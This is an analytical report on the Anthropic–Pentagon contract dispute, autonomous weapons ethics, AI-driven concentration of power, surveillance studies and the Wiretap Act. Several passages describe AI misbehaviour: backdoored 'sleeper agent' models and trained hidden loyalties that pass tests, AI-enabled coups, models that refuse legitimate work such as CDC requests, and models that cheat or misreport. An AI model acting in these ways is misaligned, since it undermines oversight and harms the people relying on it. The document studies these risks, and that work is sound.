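The limit is hard to define, though. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University says that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans". Peter Asaro, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, says that asking an AI to look at any mass data collection is mass surveillance by definition. By that definition, the limit would rule out much ordinary intelligence work. The limit also protects only Americans, as some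 foreign readers of Amodei's statement complained.

### The Pentagon's case

In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI. His main argument was that Congress and the courts determine what is lawful and an elected president commands the armed forces, so a supplier that adds its own prohibitions takes some decisions about military AI away from people who answer to voters. Hegseth wrote on X that the president and the American people would determine the military's future, "not unelected tech executives".

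The Pentagon also had practical complaints. A senior official told Axios that Anthropic's limits had "considerable gray area" around them and that negotiating individual uses was unworkable. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. US forces reportedly used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Afterwards, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir, the contractor that supplied Claude, about the model's use in the raid. The question alarmed the Pentagon, though Anthropic denies that it signalled disapproval.

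Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, put the case more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

The democratic argument is strong where lawmakers have considered a question and settled it. It is weaker for purchased records. The law leaves their use open mainly because it was written when people had to do the searching, and the government would be using them to watch the voters it answers to.

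One supplier's refusal also can't block the military while others are willing to sell. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and Amodei offered to help it switch to one of them. But if every leading developer kept the same limits, a handful of executives would in fact be deciding what the military could do.

### The label and two lawsuits

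Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. The label is meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

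On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon made the label formal on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

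Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, in separate courts, as the two laws require. In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to suspend the label in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with how the military gets AI during an active conflict.

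| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was Anthropic a risk under that law? | No, because it had openly insisted on contract terms | Yes, the Pentagon had "ample support" for thinking so |
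| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish the company's public criticism | Because the company refused a contract term |
| Did it treat the company fairly? | No, it gave no notice before acting | Yes, it gave prompt notice and a fair chance to object |
| Result | Lin struck down the label and blocked the wider bans | The judges upheld the label by two votes to one |

Neither court can overrule the other, and both results can stand because the laws differ. The label upheld in Washington keeps the military and its contractors from using Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin's ruling still blocks Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government's lawyers conceded had no basis in law. Because Lin also accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude whenever it liked, the Washington ruling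 mainly gave the Pentagon the power to keep Claude out of the work contractors do for it.

The rulings conflict over why the Pentagon acted, and both motives were probably present. Hegseth's deadline concerned a contract term, as the Washington judges said, but that doesn't explain why he barred contractors from using Claude in non-military work. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had praised Claude and given Anthropic a top secret clearance while the same limits were in force, and that it didn't mention a supply chain risk until after the argument became public.

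On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

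### How reliability came up in court

Neither court decided whether Claude was good enough for autonomous weapons. Hegseth had called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" when he met Amodei.

Reliability mattered more as an argument for the Pentagon than for Anthropic. At the Washington hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the government could justify the supply-risk label simply because the model was unpredictable and the government distrusted its supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Neomi Rao as saying, "This is a fundamental black box." In their September opinion, the judges took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's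 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Lin's findings suggest that danger was small for the two disputed limits. Once Claude runs on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't change the model, switch it off or see what users ask. The limits were contractual promises that the company had no technical means of enforcing. The government's lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black box model.

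Claude's training is a more plausible source of trouble, because it can make the model refuse a legitimate request even when the contract permits it. The Washington judges noted that this had happened to government users more than once. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Such refusals are a good reason to test a model before relying on it, but any developer's model can wrongly refuse requests.

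A supplier that says its model is too unreliable for weapons invites the question of why the military should rely on it at all. A good answer is that an analyst can catch a mistake in an intelligence summary, while a fully autonomous weapon may kill someone before anybody notices. But this answer is harder to give in a public argument about who can be trusted than in an engineering meeting.

### The older debate about autonomous weapons

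Anthropic's position on weapons is close to the one the roboticist Ronald Arkin has held since the late 2000s. Arkin argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot would not act out of panic or revenge, and it could hold its fire when threatened because it has no life to protect. He pointed to a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. He proposed software that would check each attack against the laws of war and block unlawful ones. He supported a moratorium on such weapons, rather than a ban, until they could do at least as well as people.

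One reply is that identifying lawful targets may be harder than it looks, because whether someone is a lawful target often depends on what they intend, which a camera can't record. A man with a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep. It is also fairer to compare the machine with a soldier who has its help than with a soldier alone.

The number of attacks matters here, as volume does with police cameras. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 50 civilians in 1,000 attacks and a machine would kill 10 in the same number. If the machine made attacks so easy that commanders ordered more than five times as many, more civilians would die than when soldiers carried them out.

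Perfect obedience to the law might not be enough either. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recalls a girl of five or six who circled his team in Afghanistan, pretending to herd goats while she reported their position by radio. He thinks the laws of war would have allowed them to shoot her, but nobody on the team suggested it. A weapon that followed every lawful order would also remove a soldier's chance to refuse, which matters if a government turns its forces on its own people.

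In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer warned against basing the case for a ban on the argument that such weapons can't tell soldiers from civilians. That kind of argument worked against landmines, which explode under a child as readily as under a soldier. But software can improve, and once it picked targets better than soldiers did, the duty to spare civilians might become a reason to use it. Rosert and Sauer proposed basing the case on human dignity instead, because however accurate the software is, a machine that kills people treats them as data to process, and nobody has recognised them as human beings before deciding that they should die.

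The dignity argument also has weaknesses. An artillery crew shelling a position it can't see doesn't recognise its victims as individuals either. Amanda Sharkey, who studies the ethics of robots, has warned against relying too heavily on dignity because people disagree about what it means. A harder problem is that a ban based on dignity could lead to more deaths. If the machine killed 10 civilians where soldiers would have killed 50, and commanders ordered no more attacks than before, the ban would result in 40 more deaths, and those 40 people might well have preferred the machine. Someone who accepts the dignity argument has to say that some ways of killing are wrong even when they save lives. Many people believe this about torture, but it is a demanding position.

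Anthropic doesn't object to autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei supports the partly autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses, and would accept fully autonomous ones if they were reliable and under proper oversight. Some of the company's allies in court may want stricter limits. Hanson Bridgett's *Amicus Brief (Catholic Theologians)* (2026), filed for Catholic theologians and ethicists in support of Anthropic, cites the Vatican's renewed call for a moratorium on developing AI weapons. People who object to any machine killing a human being can agree with Anthropic today, but they may stop agreeing when the technology improves.

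Weapons with a human in charge may raise the same worries. Asaro points to reports that the Israeli military's Lavender and Gospel systems produce very long lists of targets for an operator to approve. These systems fall outside Anthropic's definition of a fully autonomous weapon because a person makes the final decision. But the limit protects very little if that person approves nearly everything, and people checking face recognition matches tend to approve them more readily when the system is accurate.

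A single set of rules can also combine limits based on reliability with limits based on principle. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those that target people. Better engineering could make a weapon predictable enough to escape the first ban, but the second would apply however well the weapon worked.

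## How could capable AI concentrate power?

Power becomes concentrated when a small group gains control over others that existing checks can no longer restrain. One of the oldest checks is that nobody can run a country or a large company alone, so leaders depend on people who can refuse their orders. Autonomous weapons could remove soldiers' chance to refuse, and AI that does office work could do the same for police analysts, civil servants and company staff.

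### Why rulers need people who can refuse

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they formally controlled almost every armed force in the country. But commanders of an elite KGB unit balked at storming the Moscow building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within days.

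Officials can also resign or leak. In 1973 Richard Nixon's attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. A third official fired the prosecutor, but the uproar helped bring about impeachment proceedings.

Human conscience is a weak check when people are frightened or used to obeying. In 1942 the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse men who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of a Polish village. Of nearly 500 men, only about a dozen immediately stepped forward.

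Still, the risk that someone will refuse or leak is a stronger check on plans that need more people. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of refusing or leaking, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1%, a plan that needs 10 people has about a 90% chance of meeting no resistance, and a plan that needs 1,000 has almost no chance. In practice, people's choices aren't independent, since fear can silence a whole office and one refusal can encourage others.

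AI reduces *n*, and reliable AI reduces it most. Suppose a government uses AI agents to compile a million files a month on its opponents, and one employee can correct 200 faulty files a month.

| Files with errors | Staff needed to correct them | Chance that none of them refuses or leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 78% |
| 0.05% | 3 | 97% |

Each step down the table leaves fewer people who could stop the programme, yet someone who objected only to errors would welcome it. A government that doesn't care whether it persecutes the wrong people could skip correcting errors and do without the staff sooner.

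The agents might refuse. But copies of one model share the same training, so probably either nearly all of them would refuse or hardly any would.

### Identifying a crowd

Face recognition shows how much labour software can save. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 contract in which a city police department in north-east China bought a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Suppose its officers photograph 10,000 protesters and want their names within a week. A person needs one second to compare two faces by eye and a minute to check the software's answer.

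| Method | Hours of work | Staff needed for a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every protester with every stored photograph by eye | 83 million | 2.1 million |
| Search by software and check each answer by eye | 167 | 4 |
| Search by software and trust the answers | Almost none | 1 |

The first method would take about as many people as China's entire uniformed police, roughly 2 million officers according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024). A police force would instead show the photographs to local officers, employers and neighbours who might know a face. This takes far fewer people, but many of them learn what the police are doing. The Moscow police found Nikolay Glukhin in less than two days and may not have had to ask anyone.

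East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed 91,000 full-time officers, or 0.6% of the population. The same share of China's population would be 8.4 million people. The Diplomat estimates that China's domestic security agency employs only about 100,000.

### What surveillance has done for governments

Software explains only part of that difference. Minxin Pei, a political scientist who studies Chinese surveillance, thinks the government's most valuable system is a network of 16 million citizens who inform on others (WBUR, 2024). These informants make up more than 1% of the population, so China still relies on people for surveillance but keeps many of them off the payroll.

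The best evidence that the machines also matter comes from Beraja and colleagues. They collected records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported in China between 2014 and 2020. Among almost 3 million government contracts, they found about 28,000 between security agencies and face recognition firms. Police bought more face recognition software in the three months after unrest in their area.

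That pattern makes it hard to tell whether the software works. Police who expect unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make it look as though face recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues used daily weather instead, because it affects whether people gather but is unrelated to earlier police purchases. They tested if weather that usually brings people out had less effect on protests where police already owned more face recognition.

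An increase of one standard deviation in police AI, roughly the typical difference between one area and another, cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. When police also had more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half, though cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no difference, which makes it less likely that the areas with more police AI were simply better governed.

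The study also supports the idea that a government needs fewer people when it uses AI. A year after buying the software, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

The software was not assigned at random, and in two of the four versions of the main test the result is only marginally significant. Beraja and colleagues measured what police bought, not how accurate the software was or how police used it, so their data can't show whether better software would have suppressed more unrest. They also caution that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI.

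Another peer-reviewed study, *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) by the political scientist Xu Xu, compared Chinese counties before and after they installed digital surveillance systems. After installation, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can identify its opponents has less need to win everyone's goodwill.

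Both studies concern older, specialised systems. The accounts of how general-purpose AI might concentrate power extrapolate from evidence like this, and from history.

### Coups that need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed account of a sudden seizure of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discussed in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). They think AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons design could make coups easier in three ways.

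Soldiers and civil servants owe their loyalty to a constitution or to the law, and some of them take that seriously. Developers could instead build AI that obeys only the head of state. A president might argue that the army must automate because its rivals are doing so, then arrange for the new systems to take orders directly from the president's office. Both steps could be legal and public. The danger would become obvious only when the president ordered the opposition's arrest and no one in the chain of command could refuse.

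**Hidden loyalties.** Someone with access to a model's training could teach it to serve them secretly and behave normally in tests. If that model later helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army might adopt a model without knowing of its loyalty. A simple version of this already works. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A model that could judge for itself when to help a secret master would be much harder to build, and perhaps harder to detect.

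A few people might have exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else's. If a company could run 100,000 copies of an AI that hacks as well as a human expert, its chief executive would control more hackers than any government has, without having to persuade people to join.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a few battalions have been enough for some coups, as long as other forces did not intervene. Plotters would therefore not have to automate a whole army.

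Keeping power takes the cooperation of more people than seizing it. After Myanmar's army took over in February 2021, doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff went on strike, and the generals could not get hospitals running normally just by ordering it. A regime whose AI could only fight would still depend on these workers. To replace them, AI would also have to treat patients, collect taxes and keep the electricity on, and today's models would do much of that badly. They would also be unreliable in a conspiracy, since they sometimes refuse, cheat or misreport what they have done.

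AI might even strengthen the check if developers trained it to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. But the document covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A company that can train a model to refuse can also train it to stop refusing, whereas a defence ministry cannot quickly change its soldiers' consciences. Governments may not want models that refuse either, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract limits suggests.

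### Losing power with no plotter

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power without anyone planning it. They argue that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need people's work, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people's work.

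In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would workers' influence over what companies make. Governments would lose several reasons to listen to citizens at the same time:

- They would collect more of their taxes from AI companies and fewer from workers.
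- Automated police and armies would not refuse orders, and could stop protests before they grew.
- AI might draft and interpret laws too complicated for citizens to challenge without more AI.

Each decision to automate could be sensible by itself. A ministry that automates benefit claims saves money, and a general who automates drones keeps up with rival armies. Anyone who holds back loses ground to competitors who automate. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit lobbying against limits on it.

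Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people may be richer than today and still vote, but officials rely on AI for advice on laws that AI has written. In the worse one, people cannot afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

This loss of power requires neither misuse nor misalignment. It could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted and no owner intended harm, and perfect reliability would only speed it up. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that making each system obey its designers is not enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete plan for preventing it.

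Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays. They think states and companies will stop caring about ordinary people once they no longer need their labour, and that power could come to depend entirely on land, capital, resources and control over AI. The title alludes to the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up badly governed. A government that lives on oil revenue needs little tax from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of its army and elite. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the resource curse as a precedent.

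The comparison with oil is only suggestive, because political scientists disagree about how much oil weakens democracy. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Democracies also treat pensioners generously, largely because they vote, even though most no longer work. The analogy therefore fits weak democracies and dictatorships better than strong democracies, though even Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and army.

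Another objection, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that gradual scenarios assume AI improves without interruption while people lose power. But mass unemployment would be hard to miss, and it would begin while people could still strike and vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion. They may be right, but voters have restrained rich industries before, and the argument depends on automation moving faster than politics.

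### Models that only their makers use

AI companies already have a mild form of exclusive access, because their staff use each new model before anyone else. This early access might become permanent, according to *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. It reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that researchers have struggled to control them in internal tests. It also describes a debate at both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or whether to train new ones at all.

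Keeping capable AI models internal for safety could still concentrate power. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals and keeps to itself a model that doubles the speed of its research. In a year it would make two years' progress while its rivals made one, so its lead would grow to 18 months. If it sold the model, its rivals could use it too.

Outsiders would also know less about what AI can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the public learned about that ability because the company chose to show it. A company could instead keep quiet about an ability to break into computers or predict markets. Mills reports that one compromise is to keep the model inside the company and give customers access through products for business and science. That would spread many of the benefits, but the company would still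 decide who gets them.

A company with a powerful internal model still needs electricity, chips, investors and permission to operate. It also loses sales by withholding its best product, which gives it a commercial reason to release the model. The bigger risk may be a partnership with a government, which could add police powers and an army to the company's technical lead.

Employees are another check. The public knows about the debate Mills reported because insiders talked. Several of them feared that executives would choose profit over safety. If AI did most of a company's research, there would be fewer insiders to speak up.

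Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it is responsible for its own use of its models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither answer addresses who should oversee a model that only its maker can use.

### Slow adoption, wide access and politics

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower change because organisations take decades to adopt a new technology, however quickly it improves. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

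The 2024 figures are out of date, but the general point is sound, and it weakens the case that AI will soon run whole economies. It is less reassuring about police and armies. Narayanan and Kapoor say that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, partly because regulators insist on safety. A secret police force has no such regulator, and a coup would need only a few organisations to adopt AI.

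Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, power concentration is among the risks that matter more than catastrophic misalignment, along with mass surveillance and democratic backsliding. They think AI amplifies weaknesses that societies already have. They propose building resilience, partly by making powerful AI widely available so that no small group has a monopoly on it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they add that restricting access is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. They acknowledge that wide access would be dangerous if AI turned out to be uncontrollable, so restricting it involves a trade-off.

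Wide access to capable AI helps people most when what they lack is knowledge. A journalist with a good model can search thousands of pages of government contracts, and a tenant can get legal advice. Access helps less when the stronger side also has more computers, data or legal authority. Someone who can afford to run ten copies of a model is at a large disadvantage against someone who can run ten million. A protester with the same face recognition software as the police still lacks their cameras, custody photographs and power of arrest.

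Pei's work supports the view that dictatorships survive for political reasons more than technical ones. He told the podcast Democracy Paradox that surveillance will remain a major obstacle to democracy in China but "will not be the decisive factor". In an interview with China Leadership Monitor, he said that other autocracies can import Chinese equipment but cannot reproduce the Communist Party's hold over workplaces and neighbourhoods, which lets it recruit informants. Beraja and colleagues found that a police contract after local unrest tripled the chance that a Chinese firm began exporting. On Pei's account, foreign customers would get better surveillance, but not as good as China's.

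That limit would weaken if AI could do the informants' work in addition to the cameras'. Many people now tell chatbots things they once told only friends, and a government that could read those conversations would learn much of what a neighbour might report. Such a system wouldn't need party members in every workplace, so a much weaker regime might be able to buy it.

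## Which rules keep their force as systems improve?

Some rules lose their force as software improves. Others still apply but fail when the user is a government or when outsiders cannot detect violations. It therefore helps to compare rules by whether they still restrict anyone when errors are close to zero, whether they bind the most powerful user, including the state, and who can enforce them.

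| Rule | Does it still bind when errors are near zero? | Does it bind the state? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and bias standards | Hardly, because good software passes | Yes, where the law covers police | Regulators, courts and people the software wrongly identified |
| Limits on purpose | Yes | On paper, but officials describe their own purposes | Supervisors and courts, if somebody keeps records |
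| Warrants | Yes | Yes, apart from emergencies and separate intelligence powers | A judge beforehand, defendants afterwards |
| Limits on database scope and volume | Yes | Yes | Courts and inspectors, who mostly have to count |
| Logs open to outside audit | Yes | Yes, if officials can't edit or withhold them | Auditors, legislators and journalists |
| Independent regulators | Yes, if their remit covers use | Only if ministers can't easily replace them or cut their budget | The regulator, usually through a court |
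| Outright bans | Yes | Yes, until the legislature repeals them | Courts, if someone has the right to sue |
| Suppliers' terms of use | Yes, unless they rest on unreliability | Weakly | The supplier, if it can see how the customer uses the product |
| Restricted access to models | Yes | No, because the state is usually among those with access | The developer or the government |

Limits on volume are the easiest to enforce because they can be checked without judging an officer's motives. South Wales Police's contract, for example, capped its watchlists at 2,000 names. But legislators can raise a cap, and limits on stored records may not cover other ways of finding the same person, such as tracing a suspect through a cousin's DNA.

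Rules that limit why officers may search are weaker than they sound, because they depend on officers telling the truth about their reasons. The Evansville officer who misused Clearview entered a real case number, and his misuse was discovered only through his department's records. The Moscow police had no duty to record their use of face recognition.

An outside audit doesn't have to be large. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 25,000 searches that British police run on their national database each month were improper. An auditor who checked 500 at random would have about a 40% chance of drawing at least one improper search, and an auditor who checked 3,000 would have about a 96% chance. Recognising an improper search is harder than drawing one, so the log has to include the image, the reason for the search and what the officer did next.

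San Francisco's ban on police use of face recognition also covered results obtained from other agencies, but officers still got other agencies to run searches, so a ban also needs someone to catch people breaking it. Regulators are more useful if they can go to court themselves, as Britain's planned watchdog could in extreme cases. Suppliers are in the weakest position against a government. For example, Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and the Pentagon had other suppliers.

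Warrants differ from the other rules because someone outside the police must approve each use in advance. The United States has had a strict version for more than fifty years.

### The Wiretap Act of 1968

Wiretapping never had much of a reliability problem. An officer who tapped a phone line heard what people said on it, so Americans argued about whether officers should be listening at all. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that a wiretap was not a search under the Constitution. Attorneys general banned federal wiretapping and then brought it back, and the Justice Department went from six wiretaps in 1940 to 517 in 1944. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress to outlaw wiretapping except for national security. The Supreme Court struck down New York's permissive wiretap law the same year and explained what a lawful wiretap statute would need. Congress chose to regulate wiretapping rather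 than ban it.

Granick, Toomey and colleagues (2019), in *Mission Creep and Wiretap Act 'Super Warrants'*, tell this history and report that the Act's first list of crimes had 24 categories, nearly all linked to national security or organised crime. Police may tap a phone only to investigate a listed crime. The other main conditions are in the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*:

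- An officer applies to a judge in writing and on oath. The judge must find probable cause to believe that someone is committing a listed crime, has committed one or is about to, and that the tap will pick up communications about it.
- The officer has to show that normal methods have failed, or explain why they would be too dangerous or unlikely to work.
- An order lasts for 30 days at most. To extend it, police have to make their case again and report what the tap has produced so far.
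- Police must keep the interception of unrelated conversations to a minimum.
- When the tap ends, police give the recordings to the judge, who seals them. The judge normally notifies the people named in the order within 90 days. Defendants see the order before trial and can ask the court to exclude evidence from an unlawful tap.

In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 48 hours. Each year, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must publish the number of applications that judges grant and refuse. All these conditions would still apply if police equipment were flawless, so the Act passes the zero-error test.

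Judges rarely refuse wiretap applications. The yearly figures in *Title III Wiretap Orders*, compiled by the privacy campaign group EPIC, add up to 73,006 wiretaps authorised and 44 refused between 1968 and 2018, or about one refusal in 1,660 applications. Judges refused five in 1972 and no more than three in any other year.

The refusal rate alone can't show that the judges are a rubber stamp, though critics take it as proof. Prosecutors know the test and have reason to hold back weak applications. A judge can also demand more evidence or approve a narrower tap, and neither counts as a refusal.

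Court interpretations of the conditions on wiretaps are better evidence. Appeals courts have held that police need not save wiretaps for a last resort, and one described the burden of proving necessity as "not extraordinarily high". In a 1978 case, agents had intercepted virtually all of a suspect's calls, though only 40% concerned the crime. The Supreme Court still let prosecutors use the evidence.

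Congress has loosened the Act too. By 2018 it had amended the list of crimes 31 times, adding offences such as mail fraud and lying on a passport application. For emails and other electronic messages, a request can be based on any federal felony, not just those on the list, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual*. The Act also gives defendants no right to exclude electronic messages that police intercepted unlawfully.

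Meanwhile, the average wiretap went from intercepting 658 communications in 1977, 40% of them incriminating, to 5,989 in 2017, 20% of them incriminating. The number of non-incriminating communications per wiretap therefore rose about twelvefold, from 390 to 4,811. Many people never learn that police listened to them. One series of California wiretaps in 2018 intercepted 1,739 people, of whom 345 had received notice by the time the state published its report, though some of the others may have been notified later.

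The number of wiretaps fell by 58%, from 4,148 in 2015 to 1,735 in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Stricter judges are an unlikely cause. Part of the latest fall came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a backlog of cases the year before. Encryption has probably contributed too, by making wiretaps less useful to police. They encountered it in 525 of the 2025 wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486 of those.

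Cost has also limited wiretapping. The average wiretap in 2025 cost $92,963 and ran for 47 days, and much of the work is listening to calls. If AI can transcribe the calls and pick out the relevant ones, a police force could afford many more wiretaps, and judges would be the only remaining limit on them.

Still, the Act has achieved a good deal. Before 1968, some telephone companies secretly ran taps for the police as a favour. Now a judge sees each application, defendants get the paperwork, and the public gets a count of wiretaps. British police run about 14 times as many face searches in a month as American judges authorised wiretaps in all of 2025. A main reason is that a face search takes minutes and needs no judge.

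The official wiretap count leaves out foreign intelligence surveillance, and prosecutors sent no report on 329 of the 2025 wiretaps. Four phone companies have reported carrying out three times as many taps as the official total, perhaps partly because one order can cover several phones.

Granick and colleagues, most of them civil liberties lawyers, think the Wiretap Act made wiretapping respectable and warn against copying it for face recognition. If legislators do copy it, they recommend an objective test of necessity, prompt deletion of innocent people's data, notice by default, and a right to exclude illegally obtained evidence even if officers acted in good faith. These changes would address most of the Act's failures, but they would not help if legislators kept adding to the list of crimes for which police can use the technology.

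A wiretap order names a line and usually a person, so a similar order would suit a search for one suspect across a city's cameras, or a request that an AI system compile a file on one person. It would work poorly for live face recognition at a crime hotspot, because police have no reason to suspect the thousands of people who walk past. A judge could still approve the watchlist and the location, roughly as the European Union requires for its exceptions.

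### What accuracy rules still achieve

Accuracy rules lose most of their power to restrict police once the software is good, but they remain worth having because some errors are always left. If the Police National Database's next algorithm returned a false match in only one search in 10,000, British police would still get about 30 a year.

A limit on the number of errors would stay more effective as systems improve than a limit on the error rate. If Parliament capped the Metropolitan Police's cameras at ten false alerts a year, about as many as they produce now, the force could scan twenty times as many faces only by cutting its error rate to a twentieth. But the police might stop reporting borderline cases as false.

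A duty to test and publish the results also matters more than the pass mark. Without the National Physical Laboratory's test, the public would not know how badly the old database software performed on Black women's faces. Every update or new threshold needs a new test.

Accuracy rules also help a wrongly accused person challenge a result. She can ask whether police used a threshold, who else the software listed as a possible match, and how often the algorithm is wrong for people like her. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams goes further and forbids the city's police to arrest anyone on a face recognition result alone. But a defendant can use such rules only if she knows that police ran a search. The Wiretap Act entitles a defendant to see the wiretap order and application at least ten days before trial, and a similar rule for face searches would let her see the match and the other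 candidates.

An accuracy standard can also help authorize a system's use. Virginia's 98% accuracy requirement was part of the law that let its police use face recognition again.

### How the US government came to control model releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It requires the director of the National Security Agency to use classified tests to set the threshold for "covered" models. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

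Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both off for all customers to be sure of complying. Export controls usually keep sensitive technology from going abroad, but in this case Americans also lost access for 19 days. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials approved a wider launch in July.

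The government finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether companies under it may share models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute has since published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the framework evidently doesn't prevent all sharing.

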